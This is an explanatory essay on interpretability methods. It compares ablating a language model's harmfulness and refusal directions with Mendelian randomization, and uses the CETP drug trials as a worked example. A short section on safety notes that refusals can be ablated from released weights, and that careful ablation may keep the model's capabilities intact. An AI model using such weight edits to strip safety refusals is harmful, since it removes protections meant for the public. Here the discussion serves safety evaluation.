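# Telling Representation Reuse from Nonspecific Damage in Neural Network Ablations

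## Why can one ablation change many behaviors?

In an ablation experiment, a researcher disables one part of a neural network while it runs and observes which behaviors change. If a language model stops refusing dangerous requests when a certain part is off, that part presumably contributed to the refusals. But ablation often also changes behaviors the researcher wasn't targeting. The same model may get more questions about a short story wrong. The network may use some of the same internal information for refusing and for reading, or the ablation may have damaged the network more generally. Geneticists face a similar problem when one gene variant affects two traits. They address it with a family of methods called Mendelian randomization, and some of its estimators might also work for neural networks.

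The most important cases here involve a safety behavior and a capability. A safety behavior is something developers train into a model to limit harm, typically refusing harmful requests. A capability is competence at a task, such as arithmetic or reading comprehension, and researchers usually measure it with a test score.

### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Layers do not overwrite it. Each layer takes the vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back, so that the stream at layer L is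 a plain sum:

h(L) = starting vector for the token + everything that earlier layers have added

Two kinds of component add to the stream: attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads move information between tokens. In "Maria gave Tom the key because he asked", for example, a head might copy information about Tom to the position of "he". MLP blocks work on each position separately. Each block consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function to get its activation, and adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that activation.

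Because of this additive design, whatever a component adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so the output of any component can influence any later component, even one many layers away, as Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Removing an early head therefore disrupts the normal working conditions of the rest of the network by changing the input to everything downstream.

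### Representations as directions

A representation is a pattern of internal activity that carries some information the model can use. The usual working assumption is that such a pattern corresponds to a direction in the space of activations: the further the vector points that way, the more strongly the information is present. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, describe a direction of this kind for the harmfulness of a request. To find it, Zhao and colleagues recorded the model's internal vectors at the last token of the user's instruction, averaged them over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, and subtracted:

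d = average vector (harmful) − average vector (harmless)

When d is scaled to length 1, its dot product with any vector h measures how strongly harmfulness is present in h. This number, h·d, is a readout. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from internal activity, gives another kind of readout.

Harmfulness in this sense differs from refusal. Zhao and colleagues took the refusal direction from a later position, the last token of the whole prompt, where the vectors group by what the model is about to do rather than by what the user asked for. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a similar division in a multilingual model, where the middle layers detect harm and refusal forms later, along a nearly perpendicular direction.

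Given a direction, ablation and steering are each one line of arithmetic. Ablation removes the component of the vector along d, and steering adds a chosen amount s of it:

ablation: h′ = h − (h·d)d

steering: h′ = h + s·d

A researcher can also ablate a whole neuron, head or block by replacing its output, for example with zero or with its average. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) classifies all of these as causal interventions because they overwrite something inside the network instead of only observing it. The paper also cautions that, while there is evidence that networks represent some concepts as directions, researchers have found representations of other shapes in some models. A harmfulness direction may therefore capture only part of what the network represents about harm.

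### Why one component holds several things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This makes ablation much harder to interpret than it would be if every neuron stood for one concept. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both competitive sports and strategic competition, which might fire on the Prisoner's Dilemma regardless of the question's moral content. Attention heads can also be polysemantic.

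The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, as long as few features are active at once. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues by the pigeonhole principle that if a layer of n neurons responds to far more than n features, the average neuron must respond to more than one.

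Features packed this way interfere with each other. Suppose the harmfulness direction and the direction for some unrelated feature have a cosine of 0.1, which is close to perpendicular. Removing 10 units along harmfulness then changes the unrelated readout by 1 unit. Later layers may filter out a change that small, but the ablation may cause similar changes in a great many other features.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to undo the packing. An SAE is a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. Each direction is called an SAE feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on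 any one token.

Ablating an SAE feature is a finer operation than ablating a neuron, but it may not isolate one concept. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that SAEs may split a concept across several features or merge related concepts into one. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical feature that fires on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles. If both are so rare that a random sample of test text contains neither, a test on that sample cannot reveal that the feature responds to both.

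### Four explanations for a side effect

Suppose a researcher tries to remove a model's harmfulness representation. The harmfulness readout drops, the model refuses less often, and its reading-comprehension score falls from 80% to 75% correct. This could happen in at least four ways.

Under reuse, the reading task depends on the harmfulness representation itself. For example, a passage might describe a shopkeeper who calls the police after looking at a customer's purchases, and the model is asked why. If later layers use the harmfulness representation to produce the answer, the ablation affects the score by removing that representation.

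Co-location doesn't require such a path. A single neuron might add to the harmfulness direction on dangerous requests and also mark reported speech, because the two features happened to be packed into the same neuron. Ablating it removes both, so the model loses the marking it needs to answer questions about who said what, even though answering them doesn't use the harmfulness direction. Interference between nearly perpendicular directions is a milder version of this, and it can affect even an ablation that targets a direction instead of a neuron.

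Nonspecific damage is loss of performance that a comparable disturbance elsewhere in the network would also have caused. Some of it is lost capacity. Li and Subramani expect some degradation from removing any set of components, relevant to the task or not. Some also comes from interventions that produce vectors unlike the network's natural ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the natural vectors of a class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one vector at the edge with the second coordinate of another can give a vector at distance √2·r from the center, outside the disc, although each coordinate is within its normal range. In the model in *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), later layers handle vectors near the familiar region well and become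 less reliable as the distance grows. A strong push therefore makes the output less coherent and less on-task, in addition to its effect on the target concept. Reading test scores would presumably drop early, since an answer about a long passage needs many steps to go right.

How far an ablation moves an activation h is only a rough guide to this kind of damage. If the next weight matrix W maps the change v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, so even a large change has no effect on that step. Grant and colleagues show that a smaller change in another direction can activate pathways that ordinary inputs leave dormant.

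The remaining possibility is that both behaviors depend on an earlier representation. A network needs to represent who does what to whom, both to tell a request for help poisoning a dog from a request for help with a poisoned dog and to answer questions about a story. Information persists in the residual stream, so components that compute harmfulness and components used for reading can both draw on this early representation. Suppose a researcher chooses what to ablate by looking for components whose ablation lowers the harmfulness readout. One of these may be an early attention head that helps build the who-does-what representation, so ablating it also impairs reading. A researcher whose only readout is for harmfulness could easily conclude that reading depends on harmfulness, even though the two share only the earlier representation.

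### What a series of interventions would show

A single ablation yields one pair of numbers, and all four explanations can produce the same pair. They come apart when the researcher tries many interventions. For intervention j, let x(j) be the change in the harmfulness readout and y(j) the change in the reading score. If the relation is roughly linear,

y(j) = β·x(j) + α(j)

where β is the number of points of reading score that one unit of harmfulness is worth, and α(j) is the direct effect, meaning whatever intervention j does to reading without going through harmfulness. Reuse means that β differs from zero. Co-location, damage and an earlier shared representation all work through α(j), and they disagree about what α(j) depends on.

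The table below illustrates the contrast with invented numbers. Each of the last four columns gives the predicted change in reading score, in points, if only one explanation applies.

| Intervention | Size of disturbance | Change in harmfulness readout | Reuse | Co-location | Nonspecific damage | Earlier representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the harmfulness direction | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
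| Remove half of it | 5 | −5 | −2.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Ablate neuron A | 5 | −4 | −2 | −6 | −1 | 0 |
| Ablate neuron B | 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Ablate an early attention head | 10 | −6 | −3 | 0 | −5 | −6 |
| Remove a random direction | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

Under reuse, with β set at 0.5, the reading score follows the readout however the researcher moves it, and a plot of the change in one against the change in the other is a straight line through the origin. Under co-location, the effect on reading depends on which component the researcher ablates. Ablating neuron A or neuron B lowers the readout equally, but only A also marks reported speech, so only ablating A lowers the reading score. Removing only the direction, which is cleaner, doesn't lower it. Under damage, the harm depends on the size of the disturbance, so disturbing a random direction by the same amount does as much harm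 as disturbing the targeted one. With an earlier shared representation, the reading score falls only if the researcher intervenes before the two paths fork.

The patterns are harder to tell apart when the interventions are poorly chosen. If the researcher had ablated only early heads, each contributing a different amount to the who-does-what representation, harmfulness and reading would fall in a fixed proportion, and the plot would show the straight line expected from reuse. Damage can also look like reuse. In the table, removing the whole harmfulness direction reduces performance more than removing half of it, and without the random direction for comparison, this would look like a dose-response relationship.

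Two further checks are weaker than they look. The first is to push the readout up as well as down. If β is constant, reuse should move the reading score in opposite directions, while damage should lower it both times. But β may well vary. A model for which every passage registers as dangerous could read worse than a normal one, in which case reuse would also lower the score in both directions. The second check is to test whether scores on arithmetic, translation and all other tasks fall along with reading, as they tend to under general damage. The problem, which Li and Subramani raise, is that a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task. Ablating it would lower all the scores and still do more harm than a random ablation of the same size.

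### Why the answer matters for safety work

Anyone who intervenes inside a model to alter a safety behavior has to decide how to handle side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue that practitioners need to know which other behaviors a steering direction will change before they apply it. Practitioners also need to know whether they can avoid those changes, which depends on the cause.

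Better intervention methods can reduce nonspecific damage. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines collateral damage as the average squared change along feature directions other than the target. Its method finds the edited vector that minimizes this quantity while reaching a chosen alignment with the target direction. Such a method can also reduce some interference, but it cannot remove a side effect that arises through the target itself, because it holds the change in the target fixed. Co-location therefore calls for a more precise intervention. Under reuse, however, the side effect comes with the target, so a developer who wants less harmfulness representation has to accept worse reading or intervene further downstream, for example on the later refusal direction.

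A team that mistakes damage for reuse may abandon a workable intervention. If it mistakes reuse for damage, it may spend months refining an ablation tool that can't be improved.

The distinction also matters for misuse, because anyone can try to ablate a model's refusals once its developer releases the weights. If dangerous capabilities reuse the representations behind refusal, removing the refusals also makes the model less capable, which offers some protection. But if the loss is only damage from a crude ablation, a more careful attacker will avoid most of it. An evaluator who ablates the refusals crudely and finds that the model performs poorly would then underestimate what it can do after a more careful ablation.

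## How does Mendelian randomization separate a causal path from a side route?

Mendelian randomization uses the same equation, y(j) = β·x(j) + α(j), with gene variants in place of interventions. Researchers usually use it to test whether something measurable in the body causes a disease or only accompanies it. People with more HDL cholesterol (cholesterol carried by high-density lipoprotein) have fewer heart attacks, but they may also exercise more, and early disease may change cholesterol levels. A randomized trial would rule out both explanations, but trials are slow, and some exposures are impossible or unethical to assign. Mendelian randomization instead relies on a kind of random assignment that happens at conception.

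### Inheritance as a randomized trial

When a parent carries two different versions of a stretch of DNA, a child inherits one of them at random. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference*, compare this to the random assignment of patients in a trial. Most of the variants used in Mendelian randomization studies are single-letter differences called SNPs (single-nucleotide polymorphisms). Suppose one version of a SNP slightly raises LDL (low-density lipoprotein) cholesterol. People with that version should resemble people without it in diet, income and exercise, so if they have more heart disease, lifestyle can't easily explain the difference. Reverse causation can't explain it either, because heart disease doesn't change the genes a person inherited.

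A variant in this role is an instrument, and it has to satisfy three assumptions:

- Relevance: the variant is associated with the exposure.
- Independence: the variant is not associated with any unmeasured confounder, meaning anything that influences both the exposure and the outcome.
- Exclusion restriction: the variant affects the outcome only through the exposure.

Researchers can check relevance by measuring the exposure in people with and without the variant. Yao and colleagues point out that researchers cannot, in general, verify the other two assumptions from data.

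All three assumptions can fail. Relevance nearly fails when a variant barely changes the exposure, which makes the estimate unstable and biased. Independence fails if, for example, two ancestral groups differ both in how common the variant is and in what they eat. It can also fail when parents' genes shape the home in which their children grow up, because the children then get both the variant and the environment from their parents. The exclusion restriction fails when the variant affects the outcome by a route other than the exposure, and most of the statistical work of the past decade has addressed this problem.

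### Vertical and horizontal pleiotropy

Pleiotropy means that one variant influences several traits. Hemani, Bowden and Davey Smith (2018), in *Evaluating the potential role of pleiotropy in Mendelian randomization studies*, observe that every positive result in Mendelian randomization is a case of it, because the variant influences both the exposure and the outcome. What matters is the route:

vertical pleiotropy: variant → exposure → outcome

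horizontal pleiotropy: exposure ← variant → outcome

Reuse of a representation corresponds to vertical pleiotropy. The neuron that adds to the harmfulness direction and also marks reported speech corresponds to horizontal pleiotropy, as does an ablation that damages the network in general. A variant can also have both routes, so that only part of its effect on the outcome passes through the exposure.

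Whether a variant counts as horizontally pleiotropic depends on which causal effect is being estimated. Hemani and colleagues describe a SNP that changes one trait by changing a gene's activity and separately influences a second trait. The SNP is a valid instrument for the gene's effect on the first trait but not for its effect on the second, so it would be a mistake to use a single list of valid variants for every outcome.

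Variants that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, a pattern called linkage disequilibrium. A SNP that affects only cholesterol may therefore seem to affect a second trait because a neighboring variant does. Colocalization methods compare the pattern of associations across the whole region to judge whether the two traits share a causal variant. A causal link through a variant requires that both traits share it, but they would also share a horizontally pleiotropic variant. Hemani and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove the pleiotropy is vertical from a single variant and summary data on only two traits.

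### The ratio estimate

Suppose the outcome for each person is a baseline, plus β times the exposure, plus everything else that affects the outcome. If the variant satisfies the independence assumption and the exclusion restriction, "everything else" has the same average among people with and without it. Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes the baseline and everything else, and leaves

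difference in outcome = β × difference in exposure

Geneticists write γ for the variant's effect on the exposure and Γ for its effect on the outcome. Then Γ = β·γ, and dividing gives the ratio estimate, or Wald ratio:

Γ/γ = β

Researchers don't have to measure the confounders, which is the main attraction of the method. The two effects, γ and Γ, can come from studies of different people, as long as the causal relationship is the same in both populations.

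Now let the variant also have a direct effect α on the outcome. Its total effect becomes

Γ = β·γ + α

and the ratio becomes

Γ/γ = β + α/γ

The error is α divided by γ, so a given side route distorts the ratio more when the variant has less effect on the exposure. If β is 0.5, α is 0.6 and γ is 2, the ratio is 0.8. If γ is only 0.2 instead, the ratio is 3.5, seven times the true value.

This derivation also assumed that β is the same for everybody. Yao and colleagues explain that the three instrument assumptions cannot determine the size of an effect without a further assumption of this kind. A weaker substitute is monotonicity, the assumption that the variant does not raise exposure in some people and lower it in others. For a yes-or-no exposure, the ratio then gives the average effect among people whose exposure the variant changed, who may not be typical.

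### Why many variants help

Comparing the ratios from several variants can partly separate β from α/γ, which is impossible with a single ratio. Jordan, Verbanck and Do (2019) argue in *HOPS* that if two traits are biologically related, they should be related whichever variant is responsible for the change. If LDL cholesterol causes heart disease, any variant that raises LDL should raise the risk of heart disease in proportion. A variant in a gene for LDL receptors and one in a gene for cholesterol synthesis should therefore give the same ratio. There is no such reason to expect matching ratios from side routes, since each goes through different biology.

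Side routes are too common for researchers to assume they are absent. Jordan and colleagues scored 767,057 variants for horizontal pleiotropy using 372 traits from the UK Biobank, a health database with hundreds of thousands of participants, and found it throughout the genome. Most of it seemed to arise because so many variants affect each trait. They cite an estimate that about 100,000 of perhaps a million independent places in the genome influence height. When several traits each depend on a tenth of the genome, many variants will affect more than one of them by chance. Neural network features that happen to share a neuron overlap in much the same way.

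To combine the ratios, researchers treat each variant as a small experiment and average the results, giving more weight to the precise ones. If s(j) is the standard error of variant j's effect on the outcome, and its effect on the exposure is known almost exactly, its ratio r(j) has a variance of about s(j)²/γ(j)². The weight is the inverse of that, hence the name inverse-variance weighted (IVW) estimate:

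w(j) = γ(j)²/s(j)²

IVW estimate = sum of w(j)·r(j), divided by the sum of w(j)

This is also the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin when each variant is a point with γ on the horizontal axis and Γ on the vertical, as in the plot of reading scores against the harmfulness readout.

In the invented example below, the true β is 0.5 and every effect on the outcome has a standard error of 0.1. Variant D has a side route. The example leaves out sampling noise to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

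| Variant | γ | α | Γ | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 400 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 900 |
| D | 2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 400 |

The IVW estimate is 1,020/1,800, or about 0.57, so one invalid variant out of four has shifted it by 13%. Hemani and colleagues say the method has a breakdown level of 0%, because even one invalid variant can bias it.

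### Cochran's Q

The disagreement between D and the others is itself informative. Cochran's Q, a statistic from meta-analysis, measures it by adding up the squared distances of the ratios from their average, with the same weights:

Q = sum of w(j)·(r(j) − IVW estimate)²

If all the variants estimate the same β, sampling noise alone should give a Q of about 3, the number of variants minus one. Q would exceed 7.8 less than 5% of the time. In the example, Q is 28, and D contributes 22 of that.

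A large Q doesn't establish horizontal pleiotropy. Hemani and colleagues list several other things that raise it. If the outcome is a yes-or-no diagnosis and researchers express effects as odds ratios, each variant estimates a slightly different quantity even when all the variants are valid. The people used to estimate γ may differ from those used to estimate Γ. Poorly measured effects on the exposure also make Q too large under the usual weights, and they pull the IVW estimate toward zero.

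A large Q also doesn't always mean that the average is biased. If the direct effects are positive as often as negative, and are unrelated to how strongly the variants change the exposure, they cancel out as the number of variants grows, and the estimate is only less precise. If they are mostly positive or mostly negative, they don't cancel, and researchers use other estimators, such as MR-Egger, which doesn't force the fitted line through the origin, or the median or mode of the ratios.

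A small Q can also be misleading. If every variant in the example instead had a direct effect of 0.3 times its γ, all four ratios would be 0.8 and Q would be zero, but the estimate would be 60% too high. Hemani and colleagues call the extreme case perfect confounding, where all the variants act on an earlier trait that influences both the exposure and the outcome. The early attention heads that help represent who does what to whom would produce this pattern. Jordan and colleagues define any genome-wide correlation between two traits' effects as vertical pleiotropy, which would count a shared upstream cause as a causal path. That may be acceptable for a score meant to pick out unusual variants, but it doesn't help determine whether one trait causes the other.

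Real data on C-reactive protein, which rises in the blood during inflammation, show how this can happen. Hemani and colleagues used 20 variants to estimate the protein's effect on coronary heart disease and got an IVW estimate of −0.13 with a standard error of 0.064, which suggests that the protein is protective. Many of those variants act on inflammation more broadly, upstream of the protein. One variant, in the stretch of DNA that controls the protein's own gene, showed essentially no effect, with an estimate of 0.009 and a standard error of 0.061. A procedure that discards outliers might well have removed that variant, although it has the shortest biological path to the protein and is probably the most trustworthy of the 20.

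### Torcetrapib and the CETP gene

Researchers now routinely use variants in or near the gene for a protein to predict what a drug against that protein would do. These variants can also help explain why a drug failed. The best precedent for the ablation problem is a group of drugs that block CETP (cholesteryl ester transfer protein), which moves cholesterol from HDL particles to LDL and similar particles. In 1990, researchers in Japan described people with no measurable CETP, who had very high HDL and somewhat low LDL. Blocking the protein looked promising because high HDL was associated with fewer heart attacks.

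Torcetrapib was the first of these drugs to reach a large outcome trial, ILLUMINATE. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) describes the results. The investigators randomized 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk to torcetrapib or a placebo, in addition to a statin. With torcetrapib, HDL rose by 72% and LDL fell by 25%, as intended. But 93 patients on torcetrapib died, against 59 on the placebo, and the investigators stopped the trial early. Heart attacks, strokes and the other events in the main outcome were also more common in the torcetrapib group, at 6.2% against 5.0%. Systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, rose by 5.4 mmHg (Kajani, Curley and McGillicuddy, 2018, *Unravelling HDL*).

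Lowering CETP might itself be dangerous, in which case every drug of this kind would be. Or torcetrapib might do something in the body besides blocking CETP. Pharmacologists call these on-target and off-target effects. In the notation above, with CETP as the exposure and blood pressure as the outcome, the 5.4 mmHg belongs to β if the effect is on-target and to α if it is off-target.

Gene variants offer a way to find out, because they can lower CETP without torcetrapib. In *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease*, Schmidt, Hunt and colleagues (2021) used variants from a narrow window around the CETP gene to estimate the effects of having less of the protein. They compared these estimates with a meta-analysis of 15 trials of four CETP drugs, involving 79,961 participants. Systolic pressure was 0.21 mmHg lower for each microgram per milliliter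 less CETP, a tiny effect but in the opposite direction from torcetrapib's. The odds of coronary heart disease were also slightly lower (odds ratio 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.99), whereas in the trials torcetrapib raised the odds of death by 56%.

Schmidt and colleagues also applied a Q test to the drugs. On-target effects should appear with every drug that blocks CETP well, just as a real causal path should appear with every valid variant. The drugs' effects on blood pressure, cholesterol and deaths differed more than chance would explain.

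Animal experiments also show that torcetrapib can raise blood pressure without acting through CETP. The drug has this effect even in rats, which don't make CETP, as the review *High-Density Lipoprotein* reports. Hemani and colleagues recommend an analogous check in people. A variant that changes how much people drink should have no effect on blood pressure among people who never drink. If it does, it must be acting through something other than alcohol. For torcetrapib, Schmidt and colleagues cite evidence of a side route through the adrenal gland and its hormone aldosterone, which regulates salt and blood pressure. Sanderson, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and future directions for Mendelian randomization*, argue that the field needs more of this kind of molecular and animal evidence, because many studies don't examine their assumptions as fully as they could.

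In the genetic comparison, having less CETP was associated with higher odds of age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the retina (odds ratio 1.31). If that link is causal, the risk comes from lowering CETP itself, so a drug that acts only on CETP could avoid the rise in blood pressure but would still put patients' eyesight at risk.

### What the other drugs add

Large outcome trials tested three more CETP drugs. The figures below are from Armitage and colleagues, Kajani and colleagues, and Schmidt and colleagues. A hazard ratio below 1 means fewer events on the drug. Each trial defined its main outcome slightly differently.

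| Drug | Participants | HDL | LDL | Systolic pressure | Hazard ratio, main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | +5.4 mmHg | 1.25 |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | about +25% | no change | +0.6 mmHg | 1.04 |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | +132% | −37% | small rise | 1.01 |
| Anacetrapib | over 30,000 | +104% | −18% | small rise | 0.91 |

Of the four drugs, only torcetrapib was clearly harmful, which fits an off-target effect. Anacetrapib was the only one with a clear benefit, and the genetic evidence might have led one to hope for more. Schmidt and colleagues explain the other two failures separately. They say that dalcetrapib blocked CETP too weakly, and that the evacetrapib trial ended after about two years, while anacetrapib's benefit took longer than that to appear in its own trial. Each explanation is reasonable, but allowing a different one for each failed drug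 could reconcile almost any set of results with a good target. Armitage and colleagues looked at the same four drugs and concluded that blocking CETP provides too little benefit for routine use.

A fifth CETP drug, obicetrapib, may settle the question. The European Commission approved it for high cholesterol in September 2026, the first approval of a CETP drug anywhere, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib* (2026). The company still has to submit the final results of the drug's outcome trial.

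### What remains uncertain

The simplest account does not easily explain the small rises in blood pressure with evacetrapib and anacetrapib, the drugs whose overall effects best match those of the gene variants. Each molecule may have its own minor side route, or strong inhibition in adults may raise blood pressure in a way that the small lifelong differences produced by common variants don't predict. The rat experiments rule out strong inhibition as the whole explanation for torcetrapib, but not for the other two drugs.

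It is also unclear how much of torcetrapib's harm came from blood pressure. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that off-target effects can't explain the failure, because they would have had to cancel an expected 25% fall in mortality from lower LDL and a 75% fall from higher HDL before doing any net harm. This arithmetic is hard to accept because the two reductions add up to 100%, which would mean no deaths at all. The 75% figure also assumes that raising HDL protects people, but Kajani and colleagues describe large genetic studies in which variants that affect only HDL had no association with heart disease. *High-Density Lipoprotein* has better evidence in dalcetrapib, which barely changed blood pressure and still didn't help.

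Identifying the right target does not show how it affects the disease. Schmidt and colleagues modeled HDL and LDL together and attributed the effect of CETP on heart disease to HDL. Armitage and colleagues attributed it to the particles that carry LDL and related fats. They cite a study of more than 150,000 people in China, where CETP variants raised HDL without lowering LDL and had no clear effect on cardiovascular events (odds ratio 0.97, confidence interval 0.91 to 1.04). That interval includes the 0.95 from Schmidt and colleagues, so the Chinese result is weaker evidence against HDL than it first appears. A researcher who used HDL rather than CETP as the exposure would still not know whether the exclusion restriction holds.

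Schmidt and colleagues also caution that genetic evidence about a drug target is a poor guide to the size of an effect, though a good guide to its direction. Variants usually change how much of a protein the body makes, whereas drugs usually change how well the protein works. Variants also act for a lifetime, while a trial typically lasts a few years.

A trial that reported in November 2026 shows how much this can matter. Genetic studies had long supported the idea that lipoprotein(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle, causes heart disease. The drug pelacarsen lowered it by 78% in a trial with more than 8,300 patients but had no effect on cardiovascular events, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026). Steven Nissen, who led the study, said in CP24's *A promising drug for an inherited heart risk flops, stunning doctors* (2026) that the result "wasn't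 a near miss". The cardiologist Kausik Ray still considers lipoprotein(a) a cause, as he told Campbell (2026) in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*. He suggests that treatment may have to start before a first heart attack or last longer, or that it may work only in patients whose other risks are uncontrolled. The trial alone can't show whether one of these explanations is right or whether the genetic variants raise the risk partly by a side route that lowering lipoprotein(a) doesn't affect.

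## How do MR-Egger, the weighted median and the mode-based estimator work?

Each variant supplies one equation of the form Γ = β·γ + α, so five variants give five equations with six unknowns, namely β and the five direct effects. *Identification and Inference with Invalid Instruments* (Kang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a system has no unique solution unless researchers restrict the direct effects. More data doesn't help, because for any value of β, some set of direct effects fits perfectly. The IVW estimate gets a unique solution by assuming that the direct effects are all zero or cancel out. MR-Egger, the weighted median and the mode-based estimator each make a different, weaker assumption, so they fail on different data.

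Two small invented datasets show how the estimators differ. Both have five variants, a true β of 0.5, equal standard errors and no sampling noise. In dataset (a), the variant with γ = 4 has a direct effect of 1 and the others have none. In dataset (b), every variant has a direct effect of 1. The weights are inverse-variance weights, which are proportional to γ² because the standard errors are equal.

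| γ | Share of weight | Γ in (a) | Ratio in (a) | Γ in (b) | Ratio in (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 7% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 16% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 29% | 3.0 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 45% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

The IVW estimate is 31.5/55, or 0.573, in (a) and 42.5/55, or 0.773, in (b), so it is too high in both. Dataset (a) is like a set of mostly clean ablations that includes one neuron with an unrelated second function. Dataset (b) is like a set in which every ablation lowers the network's performance by the same extra amount, however far it moves the readout.

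### MR-Egger

Bowden, Davey Smith and Burgess (2015) adapted this method in *Mendelian randomization with invalid instruments* from Egger regression, which meta-analysts use to check whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. A weak variant resembles a small study. Its ratio is off by α/γ, which is large when γ is small. If the direct effects mostly have the same sign, the weak variants' ratios are mostly off in the same direction. In (b) the ratio falls steadily from 1.5 for the weakest variant to 0.7 for the strongest.

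Unlike IVW, MR-Egger doesn't force the fitted line through the origin. The researcher first flips signs where necessary so that every γ is positive, and then fits an ordinary weighted regression line to the points. With v(j) = 1/s(j)² as the weights, and γ̄ and Γ̄ as the weighted averages,

slope = sum of v(j)·(γ(j) − γ̄)·(Γ(j) − Γ̄), divided by the sum of v(j)·(γ(j) − γ̄)²

intercept = Γ̄ − slope·γ̄

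The slope estimates β. The intercept is the effect on the outcome predicted for a variant that doesn't change the exposure, so it estimates the average direct effect. An intercept clearly different from zero suggests that the IVW estimate is biased.

In (b), γ̄ is 3 and Γ̄ is 2.5. The numerator is 2 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 2 = 5 and the denominator is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, so the slope is 0.5 and the intercept is 2.5 − 0.5 × 3 = 1. Both equal the true values, even though none of the five variants is a valid instrument.

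In (a), Γ̄ is 1.7, the numerator is 6, and the slope is 0.6, which is further from the true effect than the IVW estimate is. The intercept is −0.1, but the true average direct effect is +0.2, so the intercept has the wrong sign.

### The InSIDE assumption

Substituting Γ = β·γ + α into the formula for the slope shows what went wrong:

slope = β + (covariance of α and γ)/(variance of γ)

MR-Egger is correct when the covariance is zero, a condition Bowden and colleagues named InSIDE (Instrument Strength Independent of Direct Effect). In (b) the direct effects are all the same, so they can't covary with anything. In (a) the only direct effect belongs to a variant that is stronger than average, which makes the line steeper. If it belonged to the variant with γ = 3, exactly the average, the slope would be 0.5 and the intercept 0.2, both correct. With γ = 2, the slope would be 0.4. Such chance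 covariances tend to average out over many variants, and formally the slope approaches β as both the sample and the number of variants grow.

More data doesn't fix a systematic violation of InSIDE. Burgess and Thompson (2017), in *Interpreting findings from Mendelian randomization using the MR-Egger method*, consider InSIDE plausible when the side routes run through unrelated traits that don't affect the exposure, but it fails when the routes run through a confounder. Suppose variant j changes a confounder by φ(j), and the confounder raises both the exposure and the outcome. A larger φ(j) then means a larger γ(j) and a larger α(j), so strong instruments have large direct effects. Burgess and Thompson add that this happens even if each variant acts through a different confounder.

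Bowden (2017), in *Misconceptions on the use of MR-Egger regression*, explains why it is circular to test InSIDE by estimating each α(j) as Γ(j) − β·γ(j) and checking whether the estimates correlate with γ(j). The two datasets illustrate the problem. In (b), InSIDE holds exactly, but using the IVW estimate of 0.773 for β gives direct effects that fall in a straight line from 0.73 to −0.36, a perfect negative correlation. In (a), InSIDE fails, but using the MR-Egger slope of 0.6 gives a correlation of zero, because least squares always leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with the predictor. Bowden concludes that a test of InSIDE needs outside data.

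### Low power, orientation and measurement error

Even when InSIDE holds, MR-Egger is imprecise. The variance of the IVW estimate depends on the sum of γ², but that of the MR-Egger slope depends on the sum of (γ − γ̄)², which measures how much the variants differ in strength. In both datasets, these sums are 55 and 10, so if the points scatter equally around both lines, MR-Egger's standard error is about 2.3 times that of IVW. If γ ran only from 2.8 to 3.2 in steps of 0.1, it would be about 21 times as large. If all the γs were identical, the slope would be undefined, because any line through the mean of the points would fit equally well.

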